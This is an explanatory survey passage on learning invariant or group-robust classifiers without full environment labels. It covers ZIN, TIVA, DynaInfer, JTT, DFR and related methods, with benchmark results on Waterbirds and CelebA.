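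## Using recorded time, place or trajectories instead of environment labels

ZIN, which Lin and colleagues propose in response to their impossibility theorem, infers environments from an auxiliary variable, such as a photograph's date or coordinates. Each example $i$ has a value $z_i$ of this variable, which may have several components. A small neural network $\rho$ turns $z_i$ into $K$ weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The weight $\rho_k(z_i)$ measures how much example $i$ belongs to environment $k$. A photograph from March might count 90% towards the first environment and 10% towards the second, and any other photograph with the same date would get the same weights. The user fixes $K$ in advance. Lin and colleagues used 2 by default and found that other values made little difference.

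### ZIN's objective

The loss in inferred environment $k$ is

$$R_k(w, \Phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_k(z_i)\,\ell\big(w(\Phi(x_i)), y_i\big),$$

where $\Phi$ extracts features and $w$ is a classifier on top of them, as in IRM. ZIN then solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w,\Phi) - R_k(w_k,\Phi)\big].$$

The first term, $R$, is the ordinary ERM loss, which keeps the predictor accurate. Each bracket compares the shared classifier $w$ with a classifier $w_k$ that uses the same features but is fitted to environment $k$ alone. If $w_k$ does better, the features relate to the class differently in that environment, and the bracket is positive. The inner maximisation finds the best $w_k$ for each environment and the split $\rho$ that maximises the total gap. The outer minimisation adjusts the features until even this split leaves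 little gap, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for this.

EIIL and ZIN both use the most damaging split. The main practical difference is that ZIN's $\rho$ takes only $z_i$ as input, so it can't separate a model's mistakes from its correct answers unless they can be predicted from $z_i$. ZIN's formula also updates the split as the predictor changes, whereas EIIL freezes its reference model, but ZIN's implementation is closer to EIIL. Lin and colleagues learn $\rho$ while the predictor trains by ordinary ERM, then freeze $\rho$ and train the predictor against the resulting split, with a gradient penalty like IRMv1's instead of the separate classifiers.

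### Which variables qualify

Write $H(Y \mid A)$ for the uncertainty about the class that remains once $A$ is known. ZIN provably finds the invariant features $X_v$ if the auxiliary variable $Z$ meets two conditions. First, no split by $Z$ may add anything about the class to what the invariant features already give:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho.$$

Second, for each spurious feature $X_s^j$, some split by $Z$ must make its relation to the class differ between environments:

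$$H(Y \mid X_s^j) - H(Y \mid X_s^j, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

The proof needs further assumptions, chiefly that the model can fit the data closely, that each feature adds some information about the class, and that combining a spurious feature with others doesn't make its penalty vanish. Under similar assumptions, Lin and colleagues show that both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, ZIN loses an invariant feature, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one. The theorems cover choosing among features that are already separate or linearly mixed, so they give no guarantee for a neural network that must learn its features from pixels.

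A timestamp could meet both conditions. Suppose all the images in the first environment of Coloured MNIST came from the first half of a year, and all those in the second environment from the second half. Knowing the shape leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the class, whether or not the images are split at midyear. Knowing the colour leaves 0.610 bits before the split and 0.595 after it, so ZIN would penalise colour. With the same timestamp on MCOLOR, the figure for colour stays at 0.610 and the figure for shape falls from 0.811 to 0.802, so ZIN would penalise shape. The timestamp would therefore distinguish the two datasets, even though they have the same pooled distribution.

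These differences are small, so the choice of $\lambda$ matters. In Coloured MNIST, adding colour to shape reduces the uncertainty about the class by 0.30 bits, while the penalty for doing so is only 0.012 bits. ZIN drops colour only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.

A caption that names the class fails the first condition, because it would let $\rho$ split the data by class. Lin and colleagues require that $Z$ be neither a direct cause nor an effect of the class. Coordinates can also fail, though less obviously. Camels may be more common in one country, and some photographs may be too blurred to show the animal's shape clearly. The country then helps to identify the animal, so splitting the data by country makes shape look unreliable.

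A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows how much a wrong choice of $Z$ can lower accuracy. They gave each example two coordinates and varied the spurious feature's reliability only along the second. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% with the second coordinate as $Z$ but 16.8% with the first, which violates the second condition. ERM's was 16.6%. When $\rho$ instead used the inputs and the class label, accuracy was 58.9%, close to EIIL's 58.7%. IRM, given the four blocks from which the data came, reached 70.0%, less than ZIN with the second coordinate. Lin and colleagues suspect that the duplicated environments lowered IRM's accuracy, since the spurious feature was equally reliable within pairs of blocks, which ZIN merged.

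### House prices, faces and satellite data

In the house price experiment, Lin and colleagues used the year of construction as the auxiliary variable $Z$. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950, tested on houses built after 1950, and measured each price relative to other houses built in the same year. For faces, they trained models to recognise smiling in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, after making smiling correlate with gender. Seven annotations served as $Z$: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby. For land cover, they classified vegetation from satellite readings, using latitude and longitude as $Z$. The training data came from outside Africa and the test data from Africa.

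| Method | House prices, mean error | House prices, worst error | Smiling, mean accuracy (%) | Smiling, worst accuracy (%) | Land cover in Africa, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.476 | 0.670 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.3 |
| EIIL | 0.963 | 1.391 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 64.8 |
| ZIN | 0.334 | 0.482 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| IRM | 0.446 | 0.682 | 78.4 | 75.0 | not run |

The errors for house prices are mean squared errors, so lower is better. Only the face task includes a comparison with true environments, because Lin and colleagues gave IRM the gender annotation there. IRM beat ERM by 27 points in worst-case accuracy on that task, and ZIN recovered about 20 of those points. House prices have no true partition, so the researchers split the data by hand into five decades for IRM, which did no better than ERM in the worst period. ZIN did better than IRM there, which shows that a learned split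 can beat an arbitrary one. Giving EIIL the year as an extra input raised its worst error slightly, to 1.420.

ZIN's result on the smiling task depended on how many annotations it had. It reached 47.6% with one, the same as ERM, and 63.5% with four. It needed seven annotations per face to approach what IRM achieved with a single gender label. The user doesn't have to know that gender is the problem, but ZIN needs more annotations than IRM. One of the seven, "high cheekbones", is also questionable because smiling lifts the cheeks. The annotation may therefore partly be an effect of the class, which the first condition forbids.

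On land cover, ZIN led EIIL by only 1.3 points, without error bars. When Lin and colleagues replaced location with climate variables, ZIN's accuracy fell to 62.5%, below EIIL's. They attribute the drop to climate carrying its own information about vegetation, which violates the first condition. This explanation relied on their knowledge of the subject. Users can't test the condition directly from the data alone, because it refers to the invariant features they are trying to find.

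### Looking for the variable among the inputs

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, try to remove this need for expertise. Their method, TIVA, searches the inputs for features that are statistically independent of the class label and then uses them as ZIN uses $Z$. This independence can be checked using the training data.

Two assumptions connect this test to ZIN's first condition. The *Markov property* means that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects can add information about it. *Faithfulness* means that every independence in the data comes from the causal structure rather than a numerical coincidence. If a feature is independent of the class, faithfulness implies that it isn't an effect of the class. The invariant features here are the class's direct causes, so by the Markov property the feature adds no information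 about the class once they are known.

The digits example shows why faithfulness matters. Suppose each file also had a flag recording whether the designers had flipped its label. They flipped a quarter of the labels in both classes, so the flag is independent of the class and passes the test. But the flag and the shape together determine the class exactly. If the data were split by the flag, shape would always predict the class correctly in one environment and incorrectly in the other, so the method would reject shape. The faithfulness assumption excludes this case.

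TIVA also requires the inputs to contain a suitable feature that is related to every spurious feature. The ordinary digits have no such feature because shape and colour both predict the class, so the impossibility result still applies to them. Random noise is independent of the class but carries no information about the spurious features. When Tan and colleagues gave TIVA only noise to use as this feature, its worst accuracy in one simulation was 55.0%, close to ERM's 57.3%.

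The method has two versions. The first is for tables of numbers and learns which columns predict the class, then keeps the others. The second is for images and other complex inputs and trains two encoders whose outputs together can reconstruct the input. One encoder's output must not predict the class, and the other's holds the remaining information. On the faces, the second version had only the images and reached a worst-case accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 67.3% for ZIN and 75.0% for IRM. The first version reached 45.7%, slightly below ERM. The better version had a worst error of 0.427 on house prices and an accuracy of 68.3% on land cover, both better than ZIN.

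The description of TIVA as working "without domain information" needs some qualification, because somebody had still recorded the side information that it had to pick out. Tan and colleagues included the time index among the inputs in the simulations, and latitude and longitude in the land-cover task. TIVA also performed poorly when the spurious feature changed little over time. In the hardest simulated setting, the version that selects columns had a worst accuracy of 34.8%, compared with 64.7% for ZIN and 59.4% for EIIL.

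### Trajectories from unknown systems

A trajectory is a record of how a system changes over time, such as the numbers of predators and prey in a forest. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, treat each underlying system as an environment. Their method, DynaInfer, infers which environment produced each trajectory. Unlike ZIN, an invariant learner that discards relations that vary between environments, DynaInfer keeps these relations in its models. Each model has shared parameters $\theta$ and a separate set $\phi_e$ for environment $e$, and it predicts the rate of change of the state $x_t$ as $h(x_t; \theta, \phi_e)$.

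DynaInfer starts from random networks and alternates between two steps. It first assigns each trajectory $i$ to the environment whose network currently predicts it best:

$$\hat e_i = \arg\min_{e} \int_0^T \left\| \frac{dx_t^i}{dt} - h(x_t^i; \theta, \phi_e) \right\|^2 dt.$$

DynaInfer then retrains all the networks on these assignments. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, with a network in place of each cluster's centre. Liu and colleagues prove that the training loss never rises between rounds if each step finds its optimum, though the procedure may stop at a local optimum. Unlike EIIL and ZIN, which choose the split that maximises a penalty on the predictor, DynaInfer chooses the split that minimises prediction error.

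The main test used the Lotka–Volterra equations for prey $m$ and predators $n$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \alpha m - \beta m n, \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = \delta m n - \gamma n.$$

Nine environments differed in $\beta$ and $\delta$, and each supplied four training trajectories. The assignments converged to the true environments before training ended. Liu and colleagues report losses for all 36 trajectories, and for each one the best network's error is less than a thousandth of the second best's. The assignments also converged to the true environments for a chemical reaction (the Gray–Scott equations) and for fluid flow (the Navier–Stokes equations), though more slowly in the more complex systems.

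The table below shows the test error with inferred labels divided by the test error with true labels, so a value above 1 means the true labels gave better predictions. LEADS and CoDA are existing methods for learning several related systems, and CoDA has two variants.

| System | LEADS | CoDA, variant 1 | CoDA, variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 1.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Chemical reaction | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
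| Fluid flow | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Most of the ratios are close to 1. By comparison, treating all the predator–prey trajectories as one environment raised LEADS's error to about 1,000 times its error with true labels. The two large ratios are based on five-run averages with standard deviations larger than the means, which suggests that a few runs settled on a poor assignment. The 0.3 ratio is hard to attribute to better labels, because the inferred labels converge to the true ones. It may reflect the path training took, or chance.

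Liu and colleagues also varied the number of environments that DynaInfer assumes. Assuming eight instead of the true nine made the predator–prey error with LEADS 15 times higher. Assuming ten or more usually made it between one and five times higher, and the method left most of the surplus environments empty. All of this evidence comes from simulations. The paper also reports an experiment on recorded robot movements, but the results are identical to the predator–prey figures, presumably by mistake, so they can't count as evidence.

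### Why a trajectory reveals more than an image

In Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the class in 80% of images in the first environment and 90% in the second. Both environments produce every combination of shape, colour and class at similar rates, so it is hard to tell which environment a single image came from. Someone who knew the two percentages would guess correctly 55% of the time at best, by choosing the second environment when colour agrees with the class and the first when it doesn't.

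In the predator–prey system, the same population sizes lead to different rates of change in different environments. With two units of prey and two of predators, the prey population changes at a rate of −1, −2 or −3, depending on whether $\beta$ is 0.5, 0.75 or 1. One exact measurement of that rate would be enough to identify $\beta$. Noise would make a single measurement less reliable, but a trajectory provides many measurements of the same system.

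That last fact is side information. If the digits were sorted into batches of 100, each known to come from a single environment, the share of images whose colour agrees with the label would identify the environment about 92% of the time. The pooled digits aren't grouped this way, but the points in a trajectory are known to share an environment. Some trajectories still don't help identify it. In a forest without predators, the prey grow at the same rate in all nine environments, because $\beta$ and $\delta$ only matter when both species are present.

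### Using a batch of test inputs

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) uses a batch of inputs from the test environment, without outcomes, to choose which features to use for predictions on that batch. The method still needs environment labels in training. It fits one predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled data, then learns from the separate training environments how summaries of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations, relate to each predictor's error.

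A small example shows why the best set of features can change. Let $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}$ and $X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}$, where every cause and noise term has variance 1 and $C_1$ is unobserved. The feature $X$ does not cause $Y$, but it carries information about $C_1$. For predictors fitted to undisturbed data, the squared error is 2 with $C_2$ alone and 1.5 with both $C_2$ and $X$. Adding noise with variance $v$ to $X$ raises the error of the predictor that uses both to $1.5 + v/4$, so $C_2$ alone is better once $v$ exceeds 2. The added noise also increases the variance of $X$, which one can measure without observing $Y$.

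Zuo and Wang applied their method to hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, treating each of 730 days as an environment and using four weather measurements as features. Its mean squared error was 33.8, against 35.1 for ordinary least squares and 30.4 for a more flexible model that let every coefficient vary with the day's weather summary. For predicting incomes across 51 states and territories, the differences between the methods were small compared with the variation between test folds. But the flexible model failed badly in Alaska when it used a fixed summary of each state. Alaska's summary was far outside the training range, and the model's error there was 24.1, against 0.89 for Zuo and Wang's method.

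No summary of the inputs can detect every change that matters. In the small example, adding noise with variance 4 to the hidden cause $C_1$ changes the distribution of $C_2$ and $X$ in exactly the same way as adding the same noise to $X$. Dropping $X$ lowers the error from 2.5 to 2 if the noise is in $X$, but raises it from 2.5 to 6 if the noise is in $C_1$. As with Coloured MNIST and MCOLOR, the right choice differs even though the observed data are the same.

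## Bird and face photographs with group labels only for validation

A small validation set with group labels can supply information that pooled training data lack, as can recorded times and places. Most of the evidence on such validation sets comes from two photograph collections, Waterbirds and CelebA.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds for their work on Group DRO by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The classes are waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) and landbirds (all other species). The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training data, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

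CelebA, the source of the smiling task, contains about 200,000 photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other colours, and the spurious attribute is gender. In the training data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the group sizes.

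| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The group labels took no extra work in either dataset. Waterbirds images were made by pasting birds onto known backgrounds, and CelebA already had annotations for hair and gender. Neither dataset therefore shows how much work it takes to find and label a rare group.

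The Waterbirds dataset also makes validation easier than it would usually be. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images but 11% of the validation images, because Sagawa and colleagues split the validation backgrounds evenly within each class. Collecting the validation set's 133 images of waterbirds on land at the training rate would take about 11,400 photographs, and someone would have to check the backgrounds of the roughly 2,600 that show waterbirds. CelebA's validation set has nearly the same group proportions as its training set.

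### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Train a first model with ERM for $T$ epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong into an error set $E$.
3. Put each example in $E$ into a new training set $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times, and every other example once.
4. Train a second model with ERM on the new set.

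The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

The first training run has to be short, because a network that trains long enough can fit every example, including the rare ones, which would leave the error set empty. A network stopped early has mostly learned the easy pattern, so its mistakes tend to be examples that break it. Liu and colleagues used 60 epochs and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$ on Waterbirds, and one epoch and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 50$ on the much larger CelebA.

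Liu and colleagues then used the training group labels, which JTT does not use, to check what was in the error set. On Waterbirds, it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. These made up 19.1% of the set, so the whole set had about 257 images. From the rates they give for the other groups, one can calculate how upweighting changes the training data.

| Group | Share of training images (%) | Share of error set (%) | Share after upweighting (%) |
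|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Landbird on water | 4 | 27 | 23 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 19 | 16 |
| Waterbird on water | 22 | 53 | 48 |

Before upweighting, waterbirds are 1.6% of the images with land backgrounds and 85% of those with water backgrounds. Upweighting changes these shares to about 56% and 68%, so the background is much less predictive of the class.

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which fit the spurious pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model gets these wrong because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Upweighting them helps, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when the researchers removed them from the error set. When they instead replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed, at 86.0%. JTT thus roughly rebalances the groups,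 partly by rebalancing the classes. The same is true on CelebA, where blond women make up about three quarters of the error set.

The table compares JTT with ERM, Group DRO, and the two label-free methods from earlier sections, CVaR DRO and LfF. Liu and colleagues tuned every method they ran using worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) |
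|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6 | 97.3 | 47.2 | 95.6 |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 82.5 |
| LfF | No | 78.0 | 91.2 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| JTT | No | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

(ERM's average of 97.3% on Waterbirds evidently weights the groups by their shares of the training data. Over the test images as they are, its group accuracies would average about 86%.)

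JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues also tested two text datasets, MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and CivilComments, where it detects toxic comments. JTT closes 48% of the gap on the first and 95% on the second, for an average of 75% over all four datasets. They report that balancing the classes alone does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments. JTT also loses more average accuracy than Group DRO on CelebA, so group labels on the training data still help with both worst-group and average accuracy.

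Unlike JTT, CVaR DRO reselects its high-loss examples throughout training. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among its selected examples varied between 1% and 10%. Liu and colleagues tried updating JTT's error set during training too. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with a new set every 10 epochs and 88.6% with a new set every 50 epochs. They don't have a theory of why a fixed set works better.

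### Tuning by average accuracy

JTT still uses the validation group labels to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, the learning rate and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). To measure how much these labels matter, Liu and colleagues tuned the same methods again using average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average (%) | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group (%) | CelebA, tuned by average (%) | CelebA, tuned by worst group (%) |
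|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

All figures are worst-group accuracies on the test set. Without the validation labels, JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, and LfF loses even more. All three methods then end up below ERM's 72.6% and 47.2%. The comparison slightly favors ERM, since Liu and colleagues tuned it by worst-group accuracy, but it still shows that the second training run achieves little by itself.

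Upweighting rare groups usually lowers average accuracy, so tuning JTT by average accuracy favours settings close to ERM, which is the same as JTT with $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$. Liu and colleagues found that tuning this way also tended to select weaker regularisation and longer training, which let a network memorise the rare examples instead of learning from them.

They also cut down the validation set to see how many labels the tuning needs.

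| Share of validation set kept | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | 76.0 | 82.2 |

JTT kept its accuracy with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images) and with a twentieth of CelebA's (993 images). Its accuracy dropped with a twentieth of the Waterbirds set, or about 60 images. Only six or seven of those show waterbirds on land, while the 993 CelebA faces include about nine blond men. The paper's caption attributes the drop to CelebA, but it appears in the Waterbirds numbers.

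So few labels are enough because they are only used to pick the best of a short list of settings. But the count of 119 depends on the Waterbirds validation set having a more even mix of backgrounds than the training set. If the 119 images had followed the training proportions, only one or two would have shown a waterbird on land. Liu and colleagues left doing without validation labels to future work, and later methods attempt it.

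### Retraining only the last layer

If some images have group labels, one can fit part of the model to those images. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked which part needs fixing. An image classifier computes features from a picture, and its last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those features. A model that fails on waterbirds in a forest might lack good features for birds, or it might have them but give more weight to the background.

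Networks trained on versions of Waterbirds were tested on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images (%) | Worst group, grey backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

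The network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 38.4% on ordinary images. But it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such images, which shows that it had learned what birds look like.

These networks had first trained on ImageNet, a general photograph dataset, so they may have already learned features of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit, the spurious feature, in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. This failed only when the digit always matched the class and the harder feature was much more complex, a car or a truck.

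Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, trains a network with ERM, discards the last layer and fits a new one on validation images, with equal numbers from each group. It keeps all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted it on ten of these balanced samples and averaged the weights. They chose the strength of the penalty by fitting on half of the validation set and checking on the other half.

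A small calculation shows what the equal numbers do. Suppose the network has one feature $b$ for the bird and one feature $s$ for the background, each either $+1$ (water) or $-1$ (land). They agree with the class with probabilities $p_b$ and $p_s$, their errors are independent, and both classes are equally common. The best last layer then computes

$$\text{log-odds of a waterbird} = b\,\ln\frac{p_b}{1-p_b} + s\,\ln\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}.$$

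If $p_b = 0.90$ and $p_s = 0.95$, the weights are 2.20 and 2.94, so the prediction follows the background whenever the two features disagree. In data with equal groups, the features are the same, but $p_s = 0.5$ and the weight on the background is $\ln 1 = 0$.

DFR needs few group labels because the feature extractor, which holds nearly all of the network's parameters, is trained without them. Each balanced sample has 532 images on Waterbirds (133 from each of four groups) and 728 on CelebA (182 from each of four groups). Even fewer images from the rare group may be enough. LaBonte and colleagues varied the amount of worst-group data used for retraining while keeping the total fixed. On average over four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group data (23 images of blond men on CelebA) brought 67% of the improvement over ERM.

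DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. These scores are well above JTT's and close to the 91.4% and 88.9% of Group DRO, which needs a group label on every training image. On MultiNLI, DFR reached 74.7%, three points below Group DRO. Both DFR and JTT need group labels on the validation set, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with these labels should use them to fit the model as well as to tune it. Their results support this, at least when the validation set is as large as it is here.

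### Balancing by class alone

LaBonte and colleagues asked how much of DFR's success comes from the group labels and how much from the retraining. They retrained the last layer on held-out data in three ways: without rebalancing, with equal numbers from each class, and with equal numbers from each group, as in DFR. Only balancing by group needs group labels.

| Retraining data | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
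|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining (class-balanced ERM) | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| As it came | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Balanced by class | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Balanced by group (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

On average over the four datasets, balancing by class reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% for unbalanced retraining. Balancing by class matched DFR on Waterbirds and nearly matched it on CivilComments, but fell 13 points short on CelebA and 6 points short on MultiNLI, where it was also worse than no retraining.

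The group sizes explain much of this. The dataset's makers gave each class in the Waterbirds validation set as many land as water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. Balancing the groups would otherwise require group labels, so the match with DFR on Waterbirds can't show that the labels are unnecessary.

In CelebA's validation set, only 6% of the blond people are men, compared with 49% of the others. Balancing the classes raises the share of blonds among men from 2% to just 11%, so being male remains strong evidence against blond hair. Balancing the groups raises the share to 50%. In MultiNLI the classes are equally common from the start, so balancing them changes almost nothing. Class balancing suits CivilComments best, because only 11% of its comments are toxic and mentions of religion, gender or other identities differ less between the classes than gender does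 in CelebA.

Balancing by class can also work without a separate validation set. LaBonte and colleagues held back a random 5% of the training data, trained on the rest, then retrained the last layer on the 5%. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced ERM on all the data, with no group labels even for tuning. It helped on every dataset except MultiNLI, where holding back data seems to have hurt training. They can't explain why it works, since the 5% has the same group imbalance as the rest.

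To do better on CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues looked for rare examples by comparing two versions of the network, one stopped early and one fully trained. Their method, SELF, adjusts the last layer on the held-out examples where the two disagree most. It reached 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI, close to DFR on both. SELF needs class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, but it goes back to using group labels for tuning. LaBonte and colleagues report that 1% of the usual number is enough. Their control result is harder to explain, because adjusting the last layer on randomly chosen CelebA images gave 80.2%, better than retraining it on the whole class-balanced set, though the results varied widely between runs.

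### When the rare group has eight training images

The rarest group has 56 examples in the standard Waterbirds training set and 1,387 in the CelebA one. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender tested five correction methods with much less data. They used CelebA's hair-colour task but did not include JTT or Waterbirds. They made two versions of the task, one with two rare groups and one with a single rare group. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, including eight training images and two validation images from each rare group.

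Besides DFR and Group DRO, they tested three methods that draw on techniques for explaining a network's decisions. P-ClArC uses labelled examples to find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute, then removes it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has also changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original class label.

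CFKD is the only one of the five methods that needs no group labels. Group DRO needs them on every training and validation image, and the other three need them on a representative part of the data. The table also includes Follicles, a set of microscope images in which the model must judge the maturity of ovarian follicles but may rely on their size instead. Its smallest group has 93 training images. Each cell gives the average of the four group accuracies, followed by the lowest.

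| Method | Hair colour, two rare groups (%) | Hair colour, one rare group (%) | Follicles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.7 / 38.2 | 76.2 / 40.6 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
| DFR | 73.1 / 35.8 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 82.7 / 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 73.0 / 39.4 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 79.2 / 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 74.4 / 38.8 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 76.6 / 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
| CFKD | 79.1 / 52.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

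DFR and Group DRO nearly double ERM's worst-group accuracy on the full CelebA, but they hardly changed it here, even with correct group labels. On Follicles, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 23 points, to the highest of any method. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions of the five datasets.

Part of DFR's failure on hair colour comes from the set-up. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to work from the same data, so they retrained the last layer on training images instead of held-out ones, contrary to Kirichenko and colleagues' advice. With eight images per group, the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On Follicles, the network initially classified only 81.6% of the retraining images correctly. The networks were also smaller than those in the earlier studies and were not pretrained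 on ImageNet, so they may have had poorer features to reweight.

CFKD's lead also needs careful interpretation. Its teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a second model trained on data with equal groups. This gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Someone without such data would have to pay an expert to look at altered images instead of labelling groups. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.

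Having only two validation images per rare group also makes it hard to choose settings reliably. Delzer and Bender chose the settings for every method except CFKD by average group accuracy on the validation set. A group of two can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single photograph moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. If one model is right on 40% of a rare group and another on 80%, the worse model will do at least as well as the better one on two random images about 35% of the time.

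On a synthetic task with coloured squares, Group DRO's average group accuracy was higher with slightly inaccurate group labels that the researchers had produced with software (64.2%) than with the true ones (61.3%). They attribute such reversals to the tiny validation groups. CFKD avoids this problem because its stopping point depends on how often the teacher agrees that an altered picture has changed class, and every picture in the dataset can contribute to that count.

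## Bird and face photographs with no group labels

JTT and DFR both rely on a validation set with group labels. Without one, JTT did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 replace those labels with information from a classifier's behaviour. If a classifier classifies birds by their background, most of the images it gets wrong show a bird on an unusual background, so its mistakes can substitute for group labels.

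### Two classifiers that copy each other's mistakes

It is hard to train a classifier that relies only on the background, because a network that trains for too long memorises the rare images and stops misclassifying them. On Waterbirds, partitioning the images by the first model's errors and then applying Group DRO gave a worst-group accuracy of 79% when the first model's training stopped at exactly the right moment, and 68% when it did not. Finding that moment normally requires group labels.

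*Cross-risk minimisation* (XRM), which Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, proposed, gets around this by training two classifiers, each on a random half of the training data. For every image, one of the two "twins" has therefore never trained on it and can't have memorised it. While they train, each twin's confident mistakes on the other's half change the labels there. If the twin that has not trained on an image predicts some class with probability $p$, the image's label changes to that class with probability

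$$\Big(p - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\cdot\frac{K}{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes this is $2p - 1$. An undecided twin ($p = 0.5$) changes nothing, which protects the labels at the start of training, when predictions are close to random. A twin that is 95% sure changes the label nine times out of ten.

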